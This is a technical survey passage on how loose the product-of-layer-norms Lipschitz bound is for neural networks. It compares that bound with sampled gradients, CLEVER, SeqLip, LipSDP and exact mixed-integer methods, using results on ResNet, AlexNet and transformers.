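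If an input and a small change v are fixed before the weights are drawn, each unit's response to v has variance 2‖v‖²/n, so the squared length of Wv is 2‖v‖² on average. The ReLU passes on only the responses of units that are on. Reversing the sign of a unit's weights switches it on or off but leaves its squared response to v unchanged, so on average half of the squared length remains. The layer and its ReLU therefore typically keep the length of v about the same.

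Over 50 layers, the norms multiply to (2√2)⁵⁰ = 2⁷⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²², while a typical change to the input stays about the same length. This gap alone does not prove that the bound is loose, because the Lipschitz constant depends on the worst input and the worst direction, chosen after the weights are known. In a space with many directions, the worst case could be far from typical.

Geuchen and colleagues studied this worst case for networks with d inputs, L hidden layers of N units and one output. Their hidden layers use variance 2/N and their output weights variance 1. With one hidden layer, the Lipschitz constant is of order √d with high probability. For deeper networks they prove that it is at least √d/4 if N is large enough compared with dL². Their upper bound on its average size is

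C × (2√2)^L × √L × √(ln(eN/(d + 1))) × √d

where C is a fixed number. The factor (2√2)^L comes from the product of the hidden layers' norms, which their proof uses to cover all inputs at once. At 50 layers, the two bounds are more than 10²² apart, so this result could not settle whether the worst case is anything like the product.

Dirksen and colleagues proved that the Lipschitz constant of very wide networks without biases lies between two fixed multiples of √(d × ln(eL)). This expression is √d at one hidden layer and only 2.2 × √d at 50. For common choices of random biases, such as normal ones, they proved an upper bound that grows with depth like √L, which is about 7 at 50 layers. The proof limits how many units can switch on or off between two nearby inputs, and therefore how much the gradient can change. The product bound for the same 50-layer network without biases is about 2 × 10²²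 × √N, so it is too large by a factor of more than 10²², up to the theorem's unstated constant.

The theorem requires the width N to be at least a constant multiple of d × L⁶ × ln(eL). For 50 layers, that expression is about 77 billion units per layer for each value in the input. No real network is close to this wide, and narrower random networks could have larger Lipschitz constants than the formula gives. The theorem shows that almost all of the 4 × 10²² is slack in the wide limit, but it does not give the slack at ordinary widths.

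In the wide limit, the product can also grow without the network becoming much more vulnerable to small input changes. Suppose the sign of the output is the predicted label and the input values are around 1 in size, so the input has length about √d. The output is then also around √d in size, and the gradient has length of order √d, so a change of length around 1 should be enough to flip the label. For an image with 150,528 values, the input has length 388, so that change is about a quarter of one percent of it. Geuchen and colleagues cite several proofs that random networks do have such small adversarial perturbations around a fixed input. Each added layer multiplies the product by 2.83 but leaves the sizes of the output and the gradient, and therefore the length of the change needed to flip the label, roughly the same.

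The product is already very large before training starts, so a large product after training is not by itself evidence that training made the network sensitive.

### When the layers align

The product bound can be exact, even in deep ReLU networks. Suppose each layer of a ten-layer network multiplies its input by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), then applies a ReLU. This matrix has norm 3 and stretches the direction (1, 1) most. If both inputs are positive, every unit stays on, and each layer triples a small change along (1, 1). The network's true Lipschitz constant is therefore 3¹⁰ = 59,049, the same as the product bound. Since the product is not always loose, whether it is loose for a given network depends on what training does to the weights.

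Training does align the layers in one class of networks. Ji and Telgarsky analysed deep linear networks, which have several weight matrices and no activation functions, with a single output that separates two classes. They assumed that a straight boundary can separate the training data and that the starting loss is no higher than that of a network that always outputs zero. They proved that under gradient flow the loss goes to zero while the weights grow without limit. Each matrix approaches rank one, meaning that it responds to a single input direction, and its output direction lines up with the input direction of the next matrix. The network's true sensitivity is the length of its overall weight vector, and the ratio of this length to the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square roots of their sums of squared weights) tends to 1. The product of spectral norms lies between the two,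 because a spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, so its ratio to the true sensitivity also tends to 1.

The proof uses the fact that, during gradient flow in a linear network, W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} − W_kW_kᵀ stays constant for each pair of neighbouring layers. As the weights grow, this difference becomes negligible relative to the two terms, so they become nearly equal. Layer k's largest outputs then point in the directions that layer k + 1 stretches most. The last layer has only one row, so it can stretch only one direction, and the near-equality makes every earlier layer stretch mostly one direction too. Ji and Telgarsky extend the main results to ordinary gradient descent, with step sizes that shrink as the weights grow, but they don't show how fast the layers align.

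Even here, a large product does not imply vulnerability. The Lipschitz constant of these networks goes to infinity, and the product follows it exactly. But Ji and Telgarsky prove that, with the logistic loss and a mild further condition on the data, the decision boundary approaches the maximum-margin boundary. Of all straight boundaries that separate the training data, this one is farthest from its nearest training point, so it tolerates the largest perturbation of every training point. The scores grow along with the Lipschitz constant, so the distance to the boundary does not shrink to zero as the product diverges.

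The proof does not carry over to ReLU networks. Each training example has its own activation pattern, and the on/off matrices between the layers break the equality between W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} and W_kW_kᵀ. Only the weaker result about sums of squared weights still holds, and it compares the sizes of the layers' weights but not their directions. A ReLU can also block the alignment directly, because a unit that is off removes its share of the stretched vector before the vector reaches the next layer.

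Ji and Telgarsky ran one preliminary experiment on a nonlinear network, a version of AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 images. For each of the last three layers, which are fully connected, they measured the spectral norm divided by the Frobenius norm. This ratio is 1 if the layer responds to only one input direction, and its smallest possible values for the three layers are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.32. With two different initialisations, the measured ratios were much larger than these minimums. They describe this as alignment "in a reduced form".

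But the ratio describes each layer separately and doesn't measure the angle between the top directions of neighbouring layers. By Scaman and Virmaux's formula, that angle matters most when one direction dominates each layer. The product is exact if the directions line up and the ReLUs leave them intact, but it overestimates by a factor of about π at every ReLU layer if the directions are random. The AlexNet measurement is compatible with both cases.

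## Gradients sampled from trained networks compared with the product

Ji and Telgarsky's AlexNet figures describe one layer at a time, so they don't measure how far the product overstates the sensitivity of a whole trained network. Several studies investigate this by comparing the product with a sampled lower bound on that sensitivity, the largest Jacobian norm found over many real inputs.

### Two bounds on the same network

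Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked the lower and upper bounds through training, for networks ranging from one hidden layer to the 50-layer image classifier ResNet-50. For the lower bound, they computed the Jacobian norm at every training input, or at a random subset for large datasets. For the upper bound, they multiplied the layers' constants, using the same rules for batch normalisation and residual blocks as in the first section. They counted every pooling layer as 1, which is too low by a factor of 2 for ResNet-50's one overlapping max-pooling layer, but this error is negligible beside the gaps they found.

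Their main interest was what they call the effective Lipschitz constant, the largest Jacobian norm at and around the inputs that the network is meant for. It fits between the other quantities like this:

sampled lower bound ≤ effective constant ≤ true constant ≤ product bound

For attacks on real images, the effective constant matters more than the true one, which may occur only at inputs far from any real image. In most of their tests, Khromov and Singh check whether the first two quantities are close. If they are, the product would be a poor guide to how the network behaves near real images, even though it could in principle still be close to the true constant.

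The first test used a classifier small enough to check almost everywhere. Its training data were 15 points from each of three overlapping clouds in a plane. The network had two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units and was trained until it labelled all 45 points correctly. The largest Jacobian norm at those points was 135.8. A dense search of a million points over the square from −5 to 5 in both directions found a maximum of 144.2, and searching a square twice as wide gave the same maximum. The product of the layers' spectral norms was 389.1. The largest norm at the training points was therefore 94% of the maximum from the dense search, while the product was 2.7 times that maximum.

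Khromov and Singh attribute this to the scores changing fastest near the decision boundary, where some training points lie. They expect the same of real datasets, because adversarial examples show that the boundary passes close to the training images.

Khromov and Singh then trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a set of 4,000 short signals in ten classes, each signal with 40 values. With 256 hidden units, the sampled bound grew 63-fold during training and the product 66-fold. With 65,536 units, the sampled bound grew 40-fold and the product only 10-fold. Khromov and Singh write that the two bounds start from similar values and rapidly drift apart. This is true of the difference between them, but the ratio of the product to the sampled bound barely changed with 256 units and fell to about a quarter of its starting value with 65,536.

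The ratio of the product to the sampled bound rose by about 5% in the narrower network and fell to a quarter of its starting value in the wider one. The product therefore grew mostly because the functions became steeper in these shallow networks. The steeper functions were not necessarily easier to attack, because training with the usual log-loss pushes the scores apart, so margins can grow along with the slopes. Khromov and Singh report no margins, but they do report that the sampled bound shrinks dramatically when measured after the softmax step.

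### ResNet-50 and the forty orders of magnitude

On ImageNet, about 1.2 million labelled photographs, the two bounds are much further apart. Khromov and Singh trained three copies of ResNet-50 for 90 epochs (passes through the training set) and measured the Jacobian at 200,000 training images. The product was around 10²⁷ before training, and the gap between the bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude during training.

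The product also grew much faster than the sampled bound late in training. Khromov and Singh fitted a power of the epoch number to each bound from epoch 60 onwards, and found exponents of 7.32 for the product and 0.49 for the sampled bound. According to these fits, the product grew about 19-fold between epochs 60 and 90, while the sampled bound rose by about 22%. The sampled gradients therefore don't support the large rise in sensitivity that the product alone would imply over those 30 epochs.

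The product is more informative in shallower networks. Khromov and Singh trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs. As the networks got wider, the sampled bound, the product and the test loss all rose until the networks had about as many weights as training images, and then fell. For the fully connected networks on MNIST1D, the product and the test loss both seemed to rise again after this fall. But when layers are added, the product grows faster than the sampled bound.

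In one experiment, adding the sampled bound to the training objective as a penalty improved the test loss of a fully connected network but hardly changed the product of spectral norms. The penalty had changed the function in a way that did not show up in the layer norms.

### What the sample can miss

Sampling can miss the inputs where a network's gradient is largest. *ExLipBaB* (2026), a method for computing Lipschitz constants exactly, starts from a theorem that a ReLU network's constant equals the largest matrix norm over all its linear pieces. Each sampled input tests one piece, so a million inputs test at most a million pieces. In two dimensions, a million points can cover a 10-by-10 square at a spacing of 0.01 and miss very little. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, a grid with only two settings per value would have 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ points.

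Khromov and Singh tried several ways to find steeper points than those in their samples. For the MNIST1D networks, they added the test set and a million blends of two inputs to the samples. The maximum over this larger set stayed much closer to the original sampled bound than to the product.

For ImageNet, they used a pretrained ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. They computed its Jacobian norm at every training image, then averaged the 1,000 images with the highest norms in pairs to check for steep regions between them. The distribution of norms shifted upwards, but by less than a factor of 2.

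This makes it unlikely that the space between photographs is full of regions many orders of magnitude steeper than the photographs themselves. But the test leaves a lot unexamined:

- An average of two photographs looks like a double exposure. An attacker starts from one photograph and makes a small change in a carefully chosen direction, and the averages do not explore such changes.
- Khromov and Singh did not run a search that starts at an image and changes it step by step to make the Jacobian norm as large as possible.
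- The averages came from ResNet-18, while the gap of 40 orders of magnitude belongs to ResNet-50.
- Places far from any photograph remain untested, and these count towards the true constant, though not towards the effective one.

In a separate experiment closer to the attacker's situation, Khromov and Singh took six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They moved each training image by up to 0.5 with a standard attack and measured the Jacobian norm at the altered images. The largest norm rose in three networks and fell in the other three, and the biggest relative increase was 4.5%, from 123.6 to 129.1. However, such an attack normally searches for points of high loss, where the Jacobian norm need not be largest.

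The sampled maximum also grows with the size of the sample. For ResNet-18, the average maximum was 220 over random subsets of 50,000 images, 249 over subsets of 200,000, and 262 over subsets of 400,000. The value for the full training set works out at about 279. Each doubling of the subset added roughly 14. At that rate, doubling the maximum would take about 20 more doublings, or a million times as many images, so more images of the same sort will not close a gap of 40 orders of magnitude. Sampling even this many takes a lot of compute, because a single Jacobian has 1,000 × 150,528 entries. Khromov and Singh estimate that covering all of ImageNet once takes almost as much compute as training ResNet-50 from scratch.

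Experiments of this kind cannot exclude a slope near 10⁴⁰ close to a photograph, but such a slope would hardly matter to an attacker. Suppose that the vector of scores never moves by more than 100 under a small change to the image. A slope of 10⁴⁰ can then last for a distance of at most 10⁻³⁸, whereas the smallest change to an 8-bit image is 1/255. Over any change that an image file can hold, the scores would move at most 100 × 255 = 25,500 times as far as the input. A product of this size therefore cannot describe an attack on a real image file, whatever the true constant of ResNet-50 is.

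The sampled values are large enough to allow attacks. With the margin of 10 assumed earlier, an attack as long as those on AlexNet in 2013 needs a stretch of only 2.8. The largest Jacobian norm at a training image for ResNet-18 is 279, or about 1,200 per unit of pixel value once we undo the standardisation of the inputs. These figures do not prove that ResNet-18 is vulnerable, because most images have smaller norms and a steep slope can change the scores without changing their order.

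### AlexNet, GoogLeNet and the choice of lower bound

Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already compared these quantities for AlexNet, the network in the 2013 argument, and for GoogLeNet, a deeper classifier. They used only the convolutional part of pretrained versions without contrast normalisation, so the outputs are image features instead of class scores. The norms of AlexNet's five convolutional layers were 0.26, 6.8, 6.5, 13.4 and 16.1.

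| Measurement | AlexNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the layers' norms | 2,510 | 9.67 × 10¹² |
| Largest Jacobian norm over 500 images | 1.44 | – |
| Largest ratio of output to input distance over a million image pairs | 0.00732 | 0.0484 |
| The same ratio with the ReLUs removed | 0.0908 | 1,100 |

These networks take pixel values from 0 to 255. If the pixels were scaled from 0 to 1, all the numbers in the table would be 255 times as large, and the ratios between them would stay the same.

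For AlexNet, the product is about 1,700 times the largest Jacobian norm, which is about 200 times the largest ratio over image pairs. Both smaller numbers are lower bounds on the network's Lipschitz constant. They differ because two photographs are usually far apart, and the ratio for a pair averages the slope over the whole distance, in whatever direction the second photograph lies. Zou and colleagues also followed the steepest direction away from an image and found that the output changed at the rate given by the Jacobian norm only for very small steps. The steepest direction also varied greatly from image to image.

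Khromov and Singh found the same tendency in their MNIST1D network with 256 units. After 50,000 epochs, the largest ratio over pairs of training inputs was 8.8, while the largest Jacobian norm was 19.4. The gap between upper and lower bounds therefore depends on which lower bound a study used, and a large gap doesn't necessarily mean that the upper bound is loose. GoogLeNet's product is 2 × 10¹⁴ times the lower bound from pair ratios, but some of that factor probably comes from the lower bound being too small.

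When Zou and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with the identity, the largest pair ratio rose 12-fold for AlexNet and about 23,000-fold for GoogLeNet (last row of the table). They attribute the gap between the product and their measurements to ReLUs and max-pooling, which tend to shrink distances, and to the kind of misalignment between layers described earlier.

In a comparison of 50 photographs of tench (a fish) with 50 images of random noise, the noise images gave much smaller Jacobian norms, which clustered tightly together. Random inputs are therefore a poor place to look for a network's greatest sensitivity.

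Zou and colleagues then used the Jacobian to attack AlexNet. They moved each of 50 photographs along its steepest direction until the network changed its label. This took movements of the order of 1,000 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 4 on the 0-to-1 scale, roughly 1% of the length of the image. This is close to the average of 2.5 for the 2013 attacks, which used an optimiser instead of a single direction. The steepest directions also fooled the network more readily than most random ones. The Jacobian at an image therefore helped to predict how to attack it, whereas the product of 2,510 contains no information about directions.

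In a small study, *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks*, Bose (2022) reports a product of 997.5 and a measured maximum of 27.9 for a fully connected network on MNIST, and 727.1 and 19.3 for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The products are 36 and 38 times the measured values. The paper treats the measured values as the true Lipschitz constants, but they are ratios over pairs of test images and therefore only lower bounds. For the MNIST network, Bose also computed a tighter upper bound of 406.7. If that bound is valid, the product overstates the true constant by a factor between 2.5 and 36.

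Bose argues that the measured values converge because the average of the batch maxima approaches the overall maximum as the batches get larger, but this would happen whether or not the values converged. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so batches of 5,000 give only two maxima, and their average is bound to be near the larger one. The overall maximum was still rising, from 27.1 with batches of 2,000 to 27.9 with batches of 5,000.

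### CLEVER and the problem of an estimated bound

Sampled gradients can replace the product as well as judge it. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that the 2013 product often gives a very loose bound. They propose a robustness score based on local gradients, called CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness).

The score starts from a guarantee like the certified radius. Let g be the difference between the score of the predicted class and that of some other class j. The other class can win only if g falls to zero. If g has local Lipschitz constant Lⱼ in a ball of radius R around the image, no perturbation shorter than

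min( g / Lⱼ , R )

can make class j win. (The factor √2 from the earlier formula disappears, because Lⱼ describes the difference between two scores instead of the whole vector.) The guarantee for all classes together is the smallest of these values. The formula stops at R because the constant applies only inside the ball, as *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to a software library that includes CLEVER, points out.

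Weng and colleagues prove this for smooth networks and for ReLU networks. Lⱼ is hard to find, so CLEVER estimates it. It draws random points from the ball in batches, records the largest gradient norm in each batch, and fits a curve to these maxima using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in random samples. CLEVER takes the curve's upper end point as its estimate of Lⱼ. This estimate can exceed every gradient norm in the sample, so it partly corrects for the points that sampling missed.

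Weng and colleagues computed the score for large ImageNet networks and found that it agreed well with the size of the perturbations that strong attacks needed. Networks with two kinds of defence also got better scores.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected to using such a score as a guarantee. A weak attack can miss small perturbations, so attacks give only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, while security needs a lower limit. CLEVER is meant to supply one, but Goodfellow wrote that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He also showed that gradient masking, in which a network's gradients give little useful information about how to attack it, makes both attacks and CLEVER overestimate the distance.

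A function of one variable shows how this can happen:

g(x) = 1 − 2,000,000 × ReLU(x − 0.5) + 2,000,000 × ReLU(x − 0.500001)

Here g is 1 up to x = 0.5, drops to −1 within a millionth of a unit, and stays there. The predicted class changes when g passes zero, so an input at x = 0.4 is 0.1 away from an adversarial example. If we sample 10,000 random points within 0.4 of this input, the chance that any lands on the drop is about 1.2%. If none does, every sampled gradient is zero, so the estimated constant is zero and the score takes its maximum value of 0.4, four times the true distance.

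For this function, the product bound of 4,000,000 is much closer than the sample to the true Lipschitz constant of 2,000,000. But the radius that follows from the product is 0.00000025, while the nearest adversarial example is 0.1 away, so the product makes the function look far more fragile than it is. The sample makes the function look safer than it is. Neither the product nor the sample gives the average slope between the input and the nearest adversarial example, which is about 10.

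*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) answered the objection by pointing out that CLEVER uses the logits, so it avoids one common form of masking, in which the final step that produces probabilities flattens out and its gradients vanish. The paper also argued that CLEVER is likely to escape a small region of masked gradients because it samples many randomly perturbed images. For defences with a layer that has no useful gradient, such as one that rounds pixel values, it extended the method to use an approximate gradient instead.

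The reply addresses particular forms of masking but not the general point. "Likely to escape" is a claim about probability, and the steep drop in the example above remains a problem even with logits and random sampling. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) agrees with Goodfellow and calls the difficulty a soundness problem, meaning that the method can declare a network safe when it isn't.

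This objection also applies to Khromov and Singh's measurements, but with less force. They trained their networks normally, with no defence that would hide gradients, and used the sampled values to study how sensitivity changes, not to certify images. Their results are good evidence that the networks are not extremely steep at typical photographs, but would be weak evidence that no attack exists within a given distance.

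*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the product as arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks in practice, because it is easy to compute, but also calls it overly conservative. One reason the paper gives is that the product bound holds for any activation with Lipschitz constant 1, including ones that slope downwards, so it does not use the fact that a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1.

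### Networks with attention

Many newer image classifiers are transformers, which usually have no product bound to compare with the sampled gradients. The product bound in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) covers only networks of linear and convolutional layers with 1-Lipschitz activations. Transformers also contain attention layers, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

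A transformer cuts its input into pieces called tokens, which for an image are small square patches. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. To find the weights, it takes the dot product of one token with each of the others and with itself, and turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1. (In a real layer, learned matrices transform the tokens first.) With two tokens, a and b, that are single numbers, and with all the matrices equal to 1, the first output is

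(a × e^(a²) + b × e^(ab)) / (e^(a²) + e^(ab))

At a = 0 the two weights are equal, the output is b/2, and the slope of the output with respect to a is 1/2 + b²/4. For b = 10 the slope is 25.5, and for b = 1,000 it is about 250,000. It grows with the square of b because a small change in a shifts weight between the tokens at a rate proportional to b, and each unit of weight that moves changes the average by b. Since b can be arbitrarily large, the slope has no upper bound over all inputs, so this layer has no finite factor to contribute to the product.

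The slope is limited if the tokens are. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves a bound for an attention layer that depends on the sizes of the vectors it receives. A query q is the vector that a token uses to look up others, a key k is the vector it is looked up by, and a value v is what goes into the average. The bound is

max(1, ‖v‖ × max(‖q‖, ‖k‖))

which grows with the square of the token size, like the slope in the example. If all three kinds of vector have length 1, the bound is 1. With that restriction, and with the GELU activation divided by its steepest slope of about 1.13, one can again build up a finite bound layer by layer, though it uses a different norm from the Euclidean one. The weight matrices of an ordinary transformer do not determine such a bound by themselves, because they don't say how large the tokens get.

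*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) instead analyses the local Lipschitz constant of each attention block, in a ball around an input, because the global constant does not exist and the local one takes less computation.

Khromov and Singh faced the same limitation with a 12-layer vision transformer. They tracked its largest Jacobian norm over 50,000 ImageNet images during training but had no upper bound to compare it with. For smaller vision transformers on CIFAR-10, they checked the sampled values against those at a million blends of images. All of these values are lower bounds, so the experiment doesn't limit how much steeper the transformers could be at other inputs.

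## Tighter guaranteed bounds and exact values

For ResNet-50, the product bound is about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the largest sampled gradient. More samples cannot show whether the product is too high or the samples miss the steepest inputs. The exact Lipschitz constant would answer this. A smaller guaranteed bound partly answers it, because it shows that the product is too large by at least the ratio of the two bounds. Computing either the exact constant or a smaller bound takes far more computation than the product, so the clearest answers come from small networks.

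### Why exact computation is hard

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A method that did this quickly for every such network would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

Their proof turns one of those problems into a question about a network whose single output is the sum of its hidden units. The gradient of this network is the sum of the rows of incoming weights for the units that are on. If the rows are linearly independent, every combination of on and off occurs for some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding up a subset of the rows.

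For the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), selecting both gives the longest sum, (3, 3), with a length of 4.24. For (2, 1) and (−2, 1), the sum is (0, 2), which is shorter than either row alone. Whether to select a row therefore depends on all the others, and with 100 units there are about 10³⁰ possible selections. Finding the best one means maximising a quadratic function of variables that are each zero or one, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

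This is a worst-case statement. With five inputs or fewer, Scaman and Virmaux get a good approximation by computing the gradient on a fine grid of points.

Approximating the constant is hard too. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) shows that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate a ReLU network's local constant with a nontrivial guarantee. The product bound, its faster rivals, and any other method that runs quickly on every network must therefore be very inaccurate on some networks.

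### Exact local values

Jordan and Dimakis compute exact local Lipschitz constants using mixed-integer programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints and requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. Their method can take exponential time.

A whole number a, either 0 or 1, can record whether a ReLU unit is on. Suppose the unit's input z lies between −5 and 5. Its output y then has to satisfy four linear constraints:

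y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 5a, y ≤ z + 5(1 − a)

The constraints force y = z if a = 1 and y = 0 if a = 0. The same variables describe the backward pass that computes the gradient, in which each unit either passes a value on or replaces it with zero. The solver then looks for the input in the region with the largest gradient. It considers only activation patterns that an actual input can produce, so the result takes the biases into account. Solvers usually need much less time than the worst case.

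The formulation covers networks with a single output. It measures the gradient by its largest entry or by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which linear constraints can express, rather than by its Euclidean length. The sum gives the exact constant for an attacker who may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. The Euclidean length of a gradient with n entries is at most this sum and at least the sum divided by √n. For a 28 × 28 image, √n = 28, so the exact constant for this attacker determines the Euclidean constant only to within a factor of 28. That is still enough to show when a product bound is thousands of times too large.

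The difficulty also depends on the size of the region. Kuang and colleagues note that local constants can be computed in polynomial time when the radius is small enough. A tiny ball around a typical input lies inside one linear piece of the network, so the local constant is the norm of the Jacobian at the centre. The computation becomes hard when the ball crosses many pieces.

### SeqLip: layers in pairs

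Scaman and Virmaux improve on the product bound with SeqLip, which keeps each on/off matrix D in the Jacobian together with the weight matrices on either side of it. The product bound drops the D matrices.

Every weight matrix is a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation or reflection. SeqLip splits the stretch of each inner matrix into two equal factors, its square roots, and assigns one to the ReLU layer on each side. The first and last matrices each have only one neighbouring ReLU layer, which gets the whole stretch. For each ReLU layer, SeqLip then finds the on/off setting that gives the largest norm, and multiplies these norms.

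In the earlier example of ten pairs of layers that alternate between diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), the product bound is 10²⁰ and the true constant is 1. SeqLip gives 10. Its factors in the middle of the network are all 1, because each matrix's large stretch lines up with the next matrix's small one, and the factors at the two ends are √10 each.

SeqLip is still loose because it allows on/off settings that no input produces, and because the worst direction for one pair need not be the direction that the previous pair sends on. Finding the worst setting is also difficult in wide layers. With 20 units in a layer, a computer can try all of the roughly one million settings. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux search step by step for a maximum, which can stop short of the true worst case. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and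 colleagues, 2019) points out that the result is then only an estimate of a bound. Wherever Scaman and Virmaux could check this shortcut against the full search, the error was at most 1%.

The tests of SeqLip used fully connected networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, and convolutional networks for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The last column gives values from a grid search for the fully connected networks and from simulated annealing for the convolutional ones. Simulated annealing is a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local optimum.

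| Network | Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Largest gradient found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| Fully connected | 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 |
| Fully connected | 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| Fully connected | 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
| Convolutional | 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| Convolutional | 5 | 790 | 335 | 22.2 |
| Convolutional | 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 |
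| Convolutional | 10 | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 107.8 |

The fully connected networks have only two inputs, so a grid search should come near their true constants. For the ten-layer network, the grid value was about 1.7 times the largest gradient over the dataset, which was 10.0, and the product was about 1,100 times the grid value. Almost all of the gap between the sample and the product therefore came from the product's overestimate. Between four and ten layers, the grid value rose less than threefold, while the product rose nearly 600-fold.

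For the ten-layer convolutional network, SeqLip lowers the bound by a factor of about five, but the bound is still about 7,600 times the largest gradient found. That gradient probably underestimates the true maximum, since in the ten-layer network with two inputs, simulated annealing found only 5.77, about a third of the value found by grid search. It is unclear from the table how much of the remaining gap comes from the search and how much from SeqLip.

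### Two product bounds for AlexNet

Scaman and Virmaux calculated a product bound of 3.62 × 10⁷ for AlexNet, about 46 times the product of the norms in Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 table. Scaman and Virmaux attribute the difference to the weights, because the two papers used different trained networks. Pooling doesn't explain it, because both papers use a Lipschitz constant of 1 for max-pooling.

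Modest differences between individual layers are enough to produce the 46-fold difference. If each of the eight norms were 1.6 times as large, the product would be 43 times as large. Two trained copies of one architecture can therefore have very different products. Scaman and Virmaux did not attack their copy, so their results are no evidence that it was 46 times easier to fool.

For AlexNet, SeqLip reduces the bound from 3.62 × 10⁷ to 5.45 × 10⁶, a factor of 6.6. The second figure is approximate because Scaman and Virmaux kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer and used the step-by-step search. In the idealised case of random directions and one dominant singular value per layer, seven ReLU layers would reduce the bound by a factor of π⁷, or about 3,000. AlexNet's layers must therefore either line up better than random ones or stretch many directions by similar amounts. Scaman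 and Virmaux leave open whether 5.45 × 10⁶ is close to the true constant.

### LipSDP

Fazlyab and colleagues' method, LipSDP, uses the fact that a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, which the product bound ignores. Suppose the input changes by u and the output by v. Then v always lies between 0 and u, and a single inequality expresses this for both rises and falls:

v(u − v) ≥ 0

Kuang and colleagues use the network σ(3x) − σ(2x) to show why it matters whether the activation σ can decrease. If the slope of σ can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the network's slope can reach 3 + 2 = 5. If σ never decreases, its slope is between 0 and 1, so the second term can only reduce the network's slope, which is then at most 3.

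For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP works as follows.

1. Take any two inputs that differ by Δx. The inputs to the hidden units differ by u = W₁Δx, because the biases cancel. The units' outputs differ by some vector v, and the network's output differs by W₂v.
2. Choose a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each hidden unit and look for a number ρ that satisfies

   ‖W₂v‖² + 2 Σ λᵢvᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖²

   for all vectors Δx and v, including vectors v that no ReLU could produce.
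3. For a real ReLU network, every term in the sum is at least zero. Removing the sum can only make the left side smaller, so ‖W₂v‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.
4. Both sides are quadratic in the entries of Δx and v. The inequality holds for all vectors exactly when a certain symmetric matrix, built from the weights, ρ and the λᵢ, has no positive eigenvalue.
5. This matrix depends linearly on ρ and the λᵢ. Finding the smallest ρ is therefore a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves to the global minimum.

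For the two-unit network ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), the best choice is λ = 1.125 for both units. This gives ρ = 5.0625 and a bound of √ρ = 2.25, compared with a true constant of 2.24 and a product bound of 4.24.

Deeper networks need one large matrix that covers all the layers. Fazlyab and colleagues offer LipSDP-Neuron, which has a separate λ for every hidden unit, and LipSDP-Layer, which has one λ per layer and is faster but looser. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) also uses multipliers that each act on a single unit, because other researchers had found counterexamples to a variant of LipSDP with a full matrix of multipliers.

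Running time rises steeply with width. On a 9-core computer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for 3,000 units, so six times as many units took about 140 times as long. For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues cut the network into short pieces, bounded each piece and multiplied the bounds, which let them handle 500 hidden layers of 100 units in 12 minutes. But multiplying the bounds adds looseness at every cut, because the directions that one piece stretches most may not line up with those that the next piece stretches most.

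### How close LipSDP comes to the true constant

Fazlyab and colleagues compared several methods on MNIST networks with five hidden layers and more than 97% test accuracy. LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller bounds than SeqLip and CPLip, a method whose computation grows exponentially with the number of layers. Fazlyab and colleagues conclude that their bounds nearly equal the true Lipschitz constants, because the bounds are close to the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they call the naive lower bound.

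The norm of the weight product can exceed a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant, so it is not a valid lower bound. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x and has Lipschitz constant 1, but removing the ReLUs gives x − (−x) = 2x, so the norm of its weight product is 2. LipSDP's result can never be smaller than this norm, because its proof covers every activation whose slope stays between 0 and 1, including the identity function. The MNIST comparison therefore shows that LipSDP nearly reaches the best value possible for a method that knows only the weights and the range of slopes, although the true constants could be lower.

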